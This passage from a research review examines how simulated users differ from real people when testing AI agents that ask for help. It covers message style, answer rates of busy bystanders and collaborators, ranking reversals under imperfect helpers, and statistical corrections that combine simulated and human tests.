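The clearest difference is that people send very short messages more often than simulated users do. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Average message length does not always show this difference. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per message and US participants about 12.5, and concluded that the conversations looked similar on the surface.

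In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number if available, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three messages. The person took eight, partly because the agent couldn't find the account at first.

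Simulators also tend to give more details at once. UserLM-8B included 4.8 order numbers, email addresses or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent doesn't need to ask for details the customer has already given, so a help rate measured with simulated customers may be too low. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent asked questions in 56.3% of its messages to people and 51.8% of its messages to simulated customers.

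When a conversation goes wrong, people are more likely than simulators to complain or repeat themselves, and less likely to try something else. GPT-4o, simulating a user, suggested an alternative in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking and the human participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to one of them anyway.

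The figures on reactions to errors are rough, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words in all the customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The word "instead", for example, counts as a change of approach even if the customer is only asking for a red suitcase instead of a black one.

### What people thought of the questions

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had asked too few clarifying questions, too many or about the right number, and whether answering took low, medium or high effort. Few studies of help-seeking agents measure burden this directly. The paper charts the answers without stating the percentages, but it reports that people's ratings on every item, including these two, were almost the same whether τ-bench counted the conversation as a success or a failure. A success rate therefore can't replace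 asking people about the burden.

People's judgements of success also differed from τ-bench's. They judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. Of the conversations it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. People may have been wrong about some conversations, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record, but they may have been right about others, for example if the agent found an acceptable solution that the rule didn't allow for.

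A language model's ratings cannot replace these answers. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale. No simulator scored above 78.3 for agreement with people's ratings, while groups of people scored 97.4 for agreement with each other. A simulated user makes no effort, so its report of low effort is only a guess about how a person would feel.

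The study's chat window showed some of the agent's intermediate steps, such as searches, which could have affected people's ratings. Some participants said this made the agent's replies seem long. An ordinary shop would probably hide the steps, and its customers might find the same questions less tiring.

### Building better simulators

The easiest remedy is to give the simulator better instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

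Information about real users can help simulated users behave more like them. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used language models for maths tutoring or writing documents. The best simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, and their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Ratings with that correlation can distinguish a good assistant from a bad one, but can't reliably rank two similar ones.

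Another approach is to train a model on the human side of real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how Naous and colleagues did this with their user language models, and reports that assistants did much worse with these more realistic users. But a lower success rate is poor evidence of realism, because an agent will also fail more often if the simulated customer confuses its role with the agent's. UserLM-8B, one of these models, did this on τ-bench.

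*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas. It used GPT-4o to describe the habits of each of 7,275 users from a public collection of chatbot conversations as commands with examples. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". A simulator follows these commands while playing the customer.

To test the method, they simulated 600 real conversations and had a language model judge whether the real and simulated users matched on five traits. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four traits rose from about 7% to 33%, so those traits still differed in most comparisons.

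They also tried the profiles on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six different models as the customer. The original instructions often include a personality, such as being "in debt and sad today, but very brief", which the researchers found that models exaggerate. The average success rates were:

| Customer's instructions | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Original τ-bench personality | 48.7% | 61.4% |
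| No personality | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Profile of a real user | 45.1% | 64.9% |

Giving simulated users personality profiles lowered average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, compared with giving them no personality. Zhu and colleagues conclude that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. But the effect ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise, depending on the simulating model and the type of task. With only six models and this much variation, the average falls could be due to chance. The test also had no human customers, so it can't show which of the three rows is closest to the results real customers would produce.

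Newer simulators imitate people's style much better. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains small models to play users, reports that its larger model scored 94.0 on the matching test from *RealUserSim*, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) learns a compact numerical description of how each user behaves and can generate new descriptions, so it can simulate users beyond those on record. A close match in style doesn't establish that an agent will succeed as often with the simulator as with people.

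Simulators can still be useful for development. Zhou and colleagues consider them valuable for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. They suggest testing agents with simulators first, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the agents' ranking stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulating models and, if possible, checking the results against people from different backgrounds.

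### Playing a customer is not the same as being one

The human results are also limited, because participants were acting out requests that researchers had given them. Someone who really wants a red suitcase is unlikely to forget the colour, but a participant reading instructions might. Some of the 28 failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on the human customer may have happened this way. If so, the agent would do better with real customers than the 45.2% measured in the study.

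Playing a role could also make people too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user in τ-bench can't abandon its goal. Paid participants can close the window, but they have a reason to finish. A real customer might give up after the fifth question and shop somewhere else. If nobody leaves, an agent can ask any number of tiresome questions without lowering its success rate.

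Customers are also unusual helpers because they started the conversation, want the result, and are waiting for a reply. A person whose robot gets stuck may be busy and may not know the answer. Simulated customers in τ-bench never ignore the agent, but people in the virtual-office experiment often ignored the lost robot.

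## How much of the measured benefit survives when real people are asked?

In the virtual-office experiment, 140 people each played an IT worker who walked from room to room servicing computers and lost points for starting a job late. Nanavati and colleagues recorded 1,260 requests from the lost delivery robot. People led it to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time. In the other 4.1% of cases, they agreed but gave wrong or accidental help.

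People helped much less when they were short of time. The researchers fitted a formula to the responses, in which the probability of helping is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and

*f* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*bρ*.

Here *h* is how helpful the person is compared with the average. Busyness, *b*, is the shortest time in which they could reach their next job divided by the time available, and *ρ* is the share of recent encounters at which the robot asked. For someone of average helpfulness, the formula gives these probabilities:

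| Time pressure | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks at every encounter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and do the job | 24% | 11% |
| Just enough time to do the job | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests made busy people less likely to help but had no clear effect on people with time to spare. The formula is smoother than the real responses, because helping didn't fall steadily across the five request frequencies tested. People also differed greatly. With no time pressure, the formula puts the chance of helping at 92% for someone one standard deviation more helpful than average and 8% for someone one standard deviation less helpful.

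A second experiment tested whether a robot could use this knowledge. Each of 100 new participants met two robots, 20 times each. One robot used the whole formula and learned from each response how helpful the person was. The other either treated everyone as equally helpful or ignored how busy people were and how often it had asked them. A robot scored 1 point for each room it found and lost 0.2 points for each request. Without help, it picked one of 31 rooms at random.

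| What the robot took into account | Requests | Times helped | Share of requests | Rooms found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, busyness and past requests | 7.8 | 3.8 | 49% | 4.3 | 2.74 |
| Busyness and past requests | 9.6 | 3.3 | 34% | 3.8 | 1.87 |
| Person only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 33% | 3.9 | 1.80 |

The robot with the full formula asked less and received more help. The differences in rooms found could be due to chance, but the differences in requests and scores were statistically significant. How often people answer therefore depends partly on the agent, and an agent gets no credit for choosing a good moment to ask if a test fixes that rate in advance.

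### Strangers and office workers

Field studies have found low answer rates too. Liang, Ricci and colleagues, in *I Can't Help Myself!* (2025), drove a remote-controlled robot around two university buildings and asked people for directions. In some sessions the robot's screen showed the operator's face. In others it showed a sound wave, and software made the operator's voice robotic, so that the robot seemed autonomous. People gave directions 34 times out of 51 (67%) when they could see a face, and 34 times out of 151 (23%) when they couldn't.

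The gap is large, but the two conditions ran on different days, so the crowds may have differed. It is also unclear whether the 151 counts individuals. Some people answered in groups, and the 34 conversations with the seemingly autonomous robot involved 47 people. If the 151 does count individuals, about 31% took part in giving directions.

An agent can't always use the answer it gets. In 47 of the 68 conversations, the words were ambiguous without a gesture, as when someone pointed and said "that way". With the seemingly autonomous robot, only 14 of the 34 sets of directions made sense without gestures. A robot that couldn't interpret pointing would therefore have received usable directions about 9% of the time. The researchers also didn't check whether the directions were correct.

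People's willingness to help can also fade. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied CoBots, armless office robots that need people to press lift buttons for them. In a survey of 50 people, whether respondents expected to help depended on how recently and how often they had been asked before, and on whether they were in a meeting. Respondents also disliked helping when they weren't needed. After walking to the lift to help, 69% would help again within eight hours if nobody else had been there, but only 47% would if someone at the lift could have helped instead.

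When the researchers first sent a CoBot between floors, it completed 66 tasks and waited one minute on average for help, even though people used the lifts only once every five to ten minutes. Many people were following the robot out of curiosity. In a later phase, after the novelty had worn off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for someone in an office. Help would have taken even longer to arrive at the lift, because the robot left before anyone came. A one-day trial of a new robot could therefore measure people's curiosity as much as their willingness to help.

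These people were mostly bystanders. In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues treat the person who requested a task differently from a bystander at the lift. They expect the requester to help because that person wants the task to succeed, and the bystander to help because pressing the button is little extra trouble. This is a design assumption, and they don't report how often either group helped, but it is a good reason not to apply a bystander's answer rate to someone waiting for their own flight booking.

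### People who share the task

In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied people who shared a task with a robot. Eighteen participants sat in a mock flat while a mobile robot worked on a job such as packing a gift box. The robot couldn't do some of the steps itself, so it had to ask for help. The researchers told participants that they could do their own work and help as little or as much as they liked.

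The MICoBot system estimates from the conversation how willing the person is to help. If the person refuses, it can explain why it needs help or offer to split the job. One participant refused to open a package because there were no scissors on the table, refused again when the robot offered to fetch them, and agreed only after the robot explained that it couldn't open the package itself. People accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after negotiation.

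Each participant also worked with a simpler planner that let a language model divide up the steps. Its acceptance rate started higher than MICoBot's, at 70%, and rose only to 75%. But it made 0.9 requests per session, compared with MICoBot's 2.9, and often attempted steps it couldn't do instead of asking for help. As a result, it completed five of the 18 jobs, while MICoBot completed 14.

MICoBot's success also took more human work, with participants spending an average of 94 seconds on steps, compared with 23 seconds with the simpler planner. Both systems' acceptance rates are probably inflated, because an experimenter was present and had told participants they must finish any step they agreed to do.

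### The benefit with an imperfect helper

In the 100-task example, asking a perfect helper about 30 tasks raises the number of successes from 60 to 84. If a share *r* of requests gets a useful answer and the agent otherwise carries on alone, it completes

60 + 24*r* tasks.

At the virtual-office rate of 29.3%, that is about 67. The gain falls from 24 tasks to seven, so the share of the benefit that remains equals the share of requests that people answer usefully.

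An agent that stops when nobody answers does worse than one that carries on. It completes 54 of the 70 tasks it doesn't ask about, plus the ones where it gets help, for a total of 54 + 30*r*, where *r* is the share of requests people answer. At 29.3%, that is about 63 tasks, four fewer than the agent that carries on, because it gives up on some it would have completed without help. If people answered fewer than 20% of its requests, it would complete fewer tasks than an agent that never asked.

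The table applies the rates from the human studies to the same example. The last column shows cost-weighted success for the agent that carries on alone, with a penalty of 0.2 per request.

| Source of the answer rate | Useful answers | Successes if agent carries on | Successes if agent stops | Cost-weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, robot seems autonomous | 23% | 65 | 61 | 0.59 |
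| Busy people in the virtual office | 29.3% | 67 | 63 | 0.61 |
| MICoBot's first requests | 55% | 73 | 71 | 0.67 |
| Strangers, operator's face visible | 67% | 76 | 74 | 0.70 |
| MICoBot after negotiation | 86% | 81 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Perfect helper | 100% | 84 | 84 | 0.78 |

An agent that never asks scores 0.60. At the virtual-office rate, asking on 30 tasks is therefore barely worthwhile, and at the lowest rate in the table it isn't worthwhile. The agent that stops when it gets no answer scores only 0.57 at the virtual-office rate.

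These figures are illustrative. The 29.3% comes from busy bystanders who gained nothing from the robot's success, and someone who gave the agent its task may answer far more often. The rates also measure different things, since Liang, Ricci and colleagues counted directions of unknown accuracy, while Yu and colleagues counted the times people agreed to do a step. MICoBot's 86% also took more messages than its 55%, so it should carry a larger penalty.

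Ignoring a request probably burdens a person less than answering it. If the penalty is 0.05 for a request that someone ignores or declines and 0.2 for one they answer, the score at the virtual-office rate rises from 0.61 to 0.64. This is one reason to penalize notifications and answers separately, as the shared-attention model does.

The answer rate also changes which policy is best. With a penalty of 0.2 per help request and a perfect helper, asking on every task scores 0.80 and asking selectively, on 30 tasks, scores 0.78. At the virtual-office answer rate, asking on every task scores only 0.52. It beats selective asking only if people answer more than 87.5% of requests, while selective asking beats never asking if they answer more than 25%. Between those rates, selective asking is best, but asking on every task would score highest in a test with a perfect helper.

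### Answers become rarer as requests increase

The formula from the virtual office suggests that the answer rate falls as the agent asks more often, whereas multiplying the gain by one answer rate assumes that the rate stays the same. Suppose the robot meets a person of average helpfulness 100 times, and each time that person has just enough time to do their own job. The formula predicts a total of 1.4 successful requests if the robot asks at 20 of those meetings, but only 0.75 if it asks at all 100.

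Under moderate time pressure, asking more often brings more help, but the gain is small relative to the number of extra requests. With 20 requests, the expected number of successes is 4.9; with 100, it is only 10.7. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the responses didn't follow the formula closely at every frequency.

A curve of success against help rate that looks steep with a perfect helper could flatten if people usefully answer a smaller share of requests as the agent asks more often. Suppose they usefully answer half of the requests when the agent asks on 30 of the 100 tasks, but only 30% when it asks on all of them. The agent completes 72 tasks either way. The 70 extra requests add no successes, whereas with a perfect helper they would have added 16.

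### Hard for the agent, hard for the helper

A single answer rate also assumes that people answer hard questions as well as easy ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this by asking people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A classifier labelled most of the photographs and passed about 1% to people because their scores fell in a range where it was unreliable.

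Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time on the pictures used to design this system. The researchers then showed 198 online participants 80 of the pictures that the classifier would hand over to a person, chosen so that the classifier classified half of them correctly. Participants who saw only the picture were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The pictures that the classifier got wrong were also harder for people. Without seeing its answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures it labelled correctly but only 50.5% of those it labelled wrongly. In a larger test set, the classifier was right on 57.7% of the pictures it passed on to people. Weighting the participants' results to match gives about 60%, so asking them would gain only about two percentage points, far less than a designer would expect by assuming that people are right 96% of the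 time. More experienced people might do better, since these participants had seen just a few practice pictures.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Telling participants that the AI had deferred, without showing its answer, raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred the picture was difficult. Showing the classifier's answer lowered accuracy on average. When that answer was wrong and participants weren't told that the AI had deferred, their accuracy was only 41.9%.

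Bondi and colleagues don't expect this exact pattern in every task. Still, it raises the possibility that showing people a shortlist, as KnowNo does, steers them towards the robot's mistakes. Testing with a perfect helper can't reveal this effect, because that helper picks the right option however the robot presents it.

### Simulated users can change between tests

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why a simulated user's faults may not cancel out when two agents face the same one. A short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", leaves most of a person's traits open, and a language model fills them in from the rest of the conversation. If one health coach uses technical language about exercise and another speaks more generally, the model may play a serious athlete for the first and someone less active for the second. The two coaches are then talking to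 different simulated people, even though the description is the same.

To detect this, the researchers ask about traits that the agent can't have changed. In one experiment, an assistant discussed a film with simulated users and took either a positive or a negative view of it. The researchers then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics. They compared the two sets of answers using

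distance = ½ × the sum, over possible answers, of |share in one condition − share in the other|.

A distance of 0 means that the answers have the same distribution in both conditions, and 1 means that the two distributions don't overlap. In experiments with surveys, books and films, most of the models tested showed substantial distances. Two of the smaller, older models showed very little difference in the film test, perhaps because they drew fewer conclusions from the conversation.

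Most models had 30 conversations per person in each condition. With that sample size, a question with two equally likely answers would show an expected distance of about 0.10 by chance, even with no real change. The researchers acknowledge this bias but don't subtract it. Better evidence comes from what happened when they added more traits to the descriptions: the estimated effect of the assistant's attitude changed at first and then settled. If both conditions had contained the same kinds of user from the start, the extra traits shouldn't have changed the estimate much.

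The study didn't test agents that ask for help, but the same problem could affect them. A simulated user with a short description might act like a programmer and answer confidently when a coding agent asks about memory allocation, but act like an ordinary customer when another agent asks what the program should do. Each agent would then get a user suited to its questions, which would hide the main disadvantage of asking technical ones.

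### Help that nobody requested

Simulation can also understate the benefit of having a person involved, because real people do more than answer questions. In the MICoBot sessions, people started an average of 2.9 exchanges and the robot started 3.6.

In RobIn Lab's *All User Study Dialog Transcripts*, participants gave help that a scripted helper limited to answering listed questions would not have given. One person told the robot that it had picked up screws instead of a drill bit, and the robot tried again. Another fetched the drill and fitted the toy car's wheels before the robot had asked for either. When the robot dropped a drill on the floor and didn't respond to two requests to pick it up, the participant picked up the drill and carried on.

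In 10 of the 68 conversations that Liang, Ricci and colleagues recorded, strangers also volunteered help beyond directions, such as offering to walk the robot to its destination or open doors. Nine of those 10 conversations were with the robot that showed its operator's face.

Yu and colleagues also tested both of their planners with simulated people on a version of the job in which the robot can fetch a package but needs a person to open it. The simpler planner completed 13 of 20 runs with a simulated person who was always willing to help, and five of six with real people. MICoBot completed 19 of 20 and six of six. The comparison is weak because there were very few runs with real people and the simulation used a simplified grid world, but it gives no sign that real people made this job harder than a fully willing simulated person did.

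In the 100-task example, volunteered help could recover part of the missing benefit. The agent fails 16 of the 70 tasks on which it doesn't ask. If someone notices and corrects a quarter of those failures, the agent succeeds on 71 tasks instead of 67 at the virtual-office answer rate. But that person has to watch the agent, which takes time and attention even if it sends no requests.

The agent also has to understand what people volunteer. One participant asked the robot to hold the toy car while they flattened the tissue paper underneath it, and the robot replied that it couldn't put the lid on the box. When another participant warned that a cup seemed to be falling, the robot asked them to open the package. Volunteered information therefore helps some agents succeed more than it helps others, and a scripted test leaves out that difference.

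For passers-by, missing answers probably outweigh these extras. The reverse could be true for someone working beside the robot who wants the job done.

### When the ranking of two agents reverses

Testing agents with a perfect helper can rank them in the wrong order, because unreliable help lowers some agents' scores more than others'. Suppose agent A completes 50 tasks alone and 90 with a perfect helper, while agent B completes 65 and 80. If people usefully answer a fraction *r* of requests, and both agents keep working when nobody answers, they complete 50 + 40*r* and 65 + 15*r* tasks. Agent A completes more tasks only if *r* is above 60%. At the virtual-office rate, agent A completes about 62 tasks and agent B about 69.

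The second virtual-office experiment allows a similar calculation using the number of requests each robot actually made. Suppose each robot had made the same requests to a perfect helper and guessed a room at its other encounters.

| What the robot took into account | Score with real people | Score with a perfect helper |
|---|---|---|
| Person, busyness and past requests | 2.74 | 6.60 |
| Busyness and past requests | 1.87 | 8.05 |
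| Person only | 1.80 | 8.63 |

The robots' ranking reverses completely when the helper is perfect. Each extra request then yields a correct room, so the robots that asked at bad moments score higher. The right-hand column shows what would happen if researchers replayed the same requests with every answer correct. It isn't a prediction, because the two robots that learn about each person would have asked a perfect helper more often.

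Yu and colleagues compared the simpler language-model planner with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for completing the task. They observed a reversal when they varied how willing their simulated people were to help.

| Chance that the simulated person agrees to help | Reinforcement learning | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
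| 70% | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 30% | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 0% | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The reinforcement-learning planner was trained only with a simulated person who always helped. The researchers also tried training it with people of varying willingness, but it never learned to complete the task. The planner's results are identical for simulated people in good and bad moods, so each total may be one set of ten runs counted twice. Even if all 20 runs were separate, the gap at 30% willingness could be chance. But the planner's fall from perfect success to almost none is too large to dismiss, and it would have ranked first in a test that used only the willing helper.

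### Testing with a range of helpers

The easiest remedy is to test agents at several answer rates. If an agent asks at most once per task and, when nobody answers, carries on as if it hadn't asked, this takes no extra runs, because its success rate lies on a straight line between the unaided and perfect-helper results. Most agents need new runs because they may ask again, wait or change their plans after a refusal. Testing four rates, as Yu and colleagues did, is enough to show whether a ranking is likely to reverse.

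Researchers can also vary how the simulated helper fails. An ignored request wastes time, after a refusal the agent knows to try something else, and a wrong answer can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. A helper that answers less often when the agent asks more, or when the question is harder, would be more realistic than one that fails at random. The virtual-office formula could serve as a first version for bystanders, but researchers would need to check its numbers before using them for another kind of helper.

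Tests with simulated users should also check whether the user's traits change with the agent being tested. After each conversation, a researcher could ask the simulated user how much programming experience they have. If the answers depend on which agent they spoke to, the comparison isn't fair. Lin, Yun and colleagues propose writing such traits into the user's description and testing again. In their survey experiment, adding general traits such as income and education at first made the differences larger for several models, while adding traits closely related to the questions reduced them. The method worked less well in conversations than in surveys, and it may not remove every difference.

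### Correcting simulated results with human tests

A small human test can correct the average result of a large simulated one. The method is the difference estimator, a standard technique in survey statistics. Researchers run simulated users on every task, pick some tasks at random for people to do as well, and use those to measure the simulation's error:

corrected success = simulated success on the other tasks + (human success − simulated success on the shared tasks).

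Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 400 tasks with simulated users. On another 100 tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time with simulated users and 66% with people. Subtracting that 14-point difference from 78% gives an estimated success rate of 64% with people.

How much this improves on the 100 human tests alone depends on how well the simulation predicts the outcomes of individual tasks. The human tests alone have a 95% margin of error of about 9.3 points. If the simulated and human outcomes differ on 16 of the 100 shared tasks, the corrected estimate has a margin of 8.4 points. If they differ on 24, the margin is 10.1 points, so adding the 400 simulated tasks has made the estimate less precise. Statisticians can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight, but that doesn't make the simulation more informative.

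The choice of tasks and people matters more than the formula. Researchers have to choose the shared tasks at random, or adjust for how they chose them, and the participants have to resemble the agent's eventual users. Each agent also needs its own correction. If simulation overstates one agent's success by 14 points and another's by 4, subtracting the average of 9 points from both still leaves a 10-point error in the comparison.

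### Reporting answers and delays

A study that reports a gain from asking for help should also report how many requests people answered usefully, answered wrongly, declined and ignored. Readers could then estimate the gain with less responsive helpers. They also need to know who the helpers were, because a paid participant, a passer-by and the person who set the task have different reasons to answer.

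A response rate means little without the time the robot waited for help. Rosenthal and Veloso counted lift users on two floors and found that someone came along about every five minutes on one and every ten minutes on the other. If people arrive at random, a robot that waits three minutes will meet someone 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% on the quieter one. If it waits ten minutes, it will meet someone 86% and 63% of the time. The same robot and people can therefore produce almost any response rate, depending on the wait. Plotting the share of requests answered against waiting time would let readers find the rate for their own deadline.
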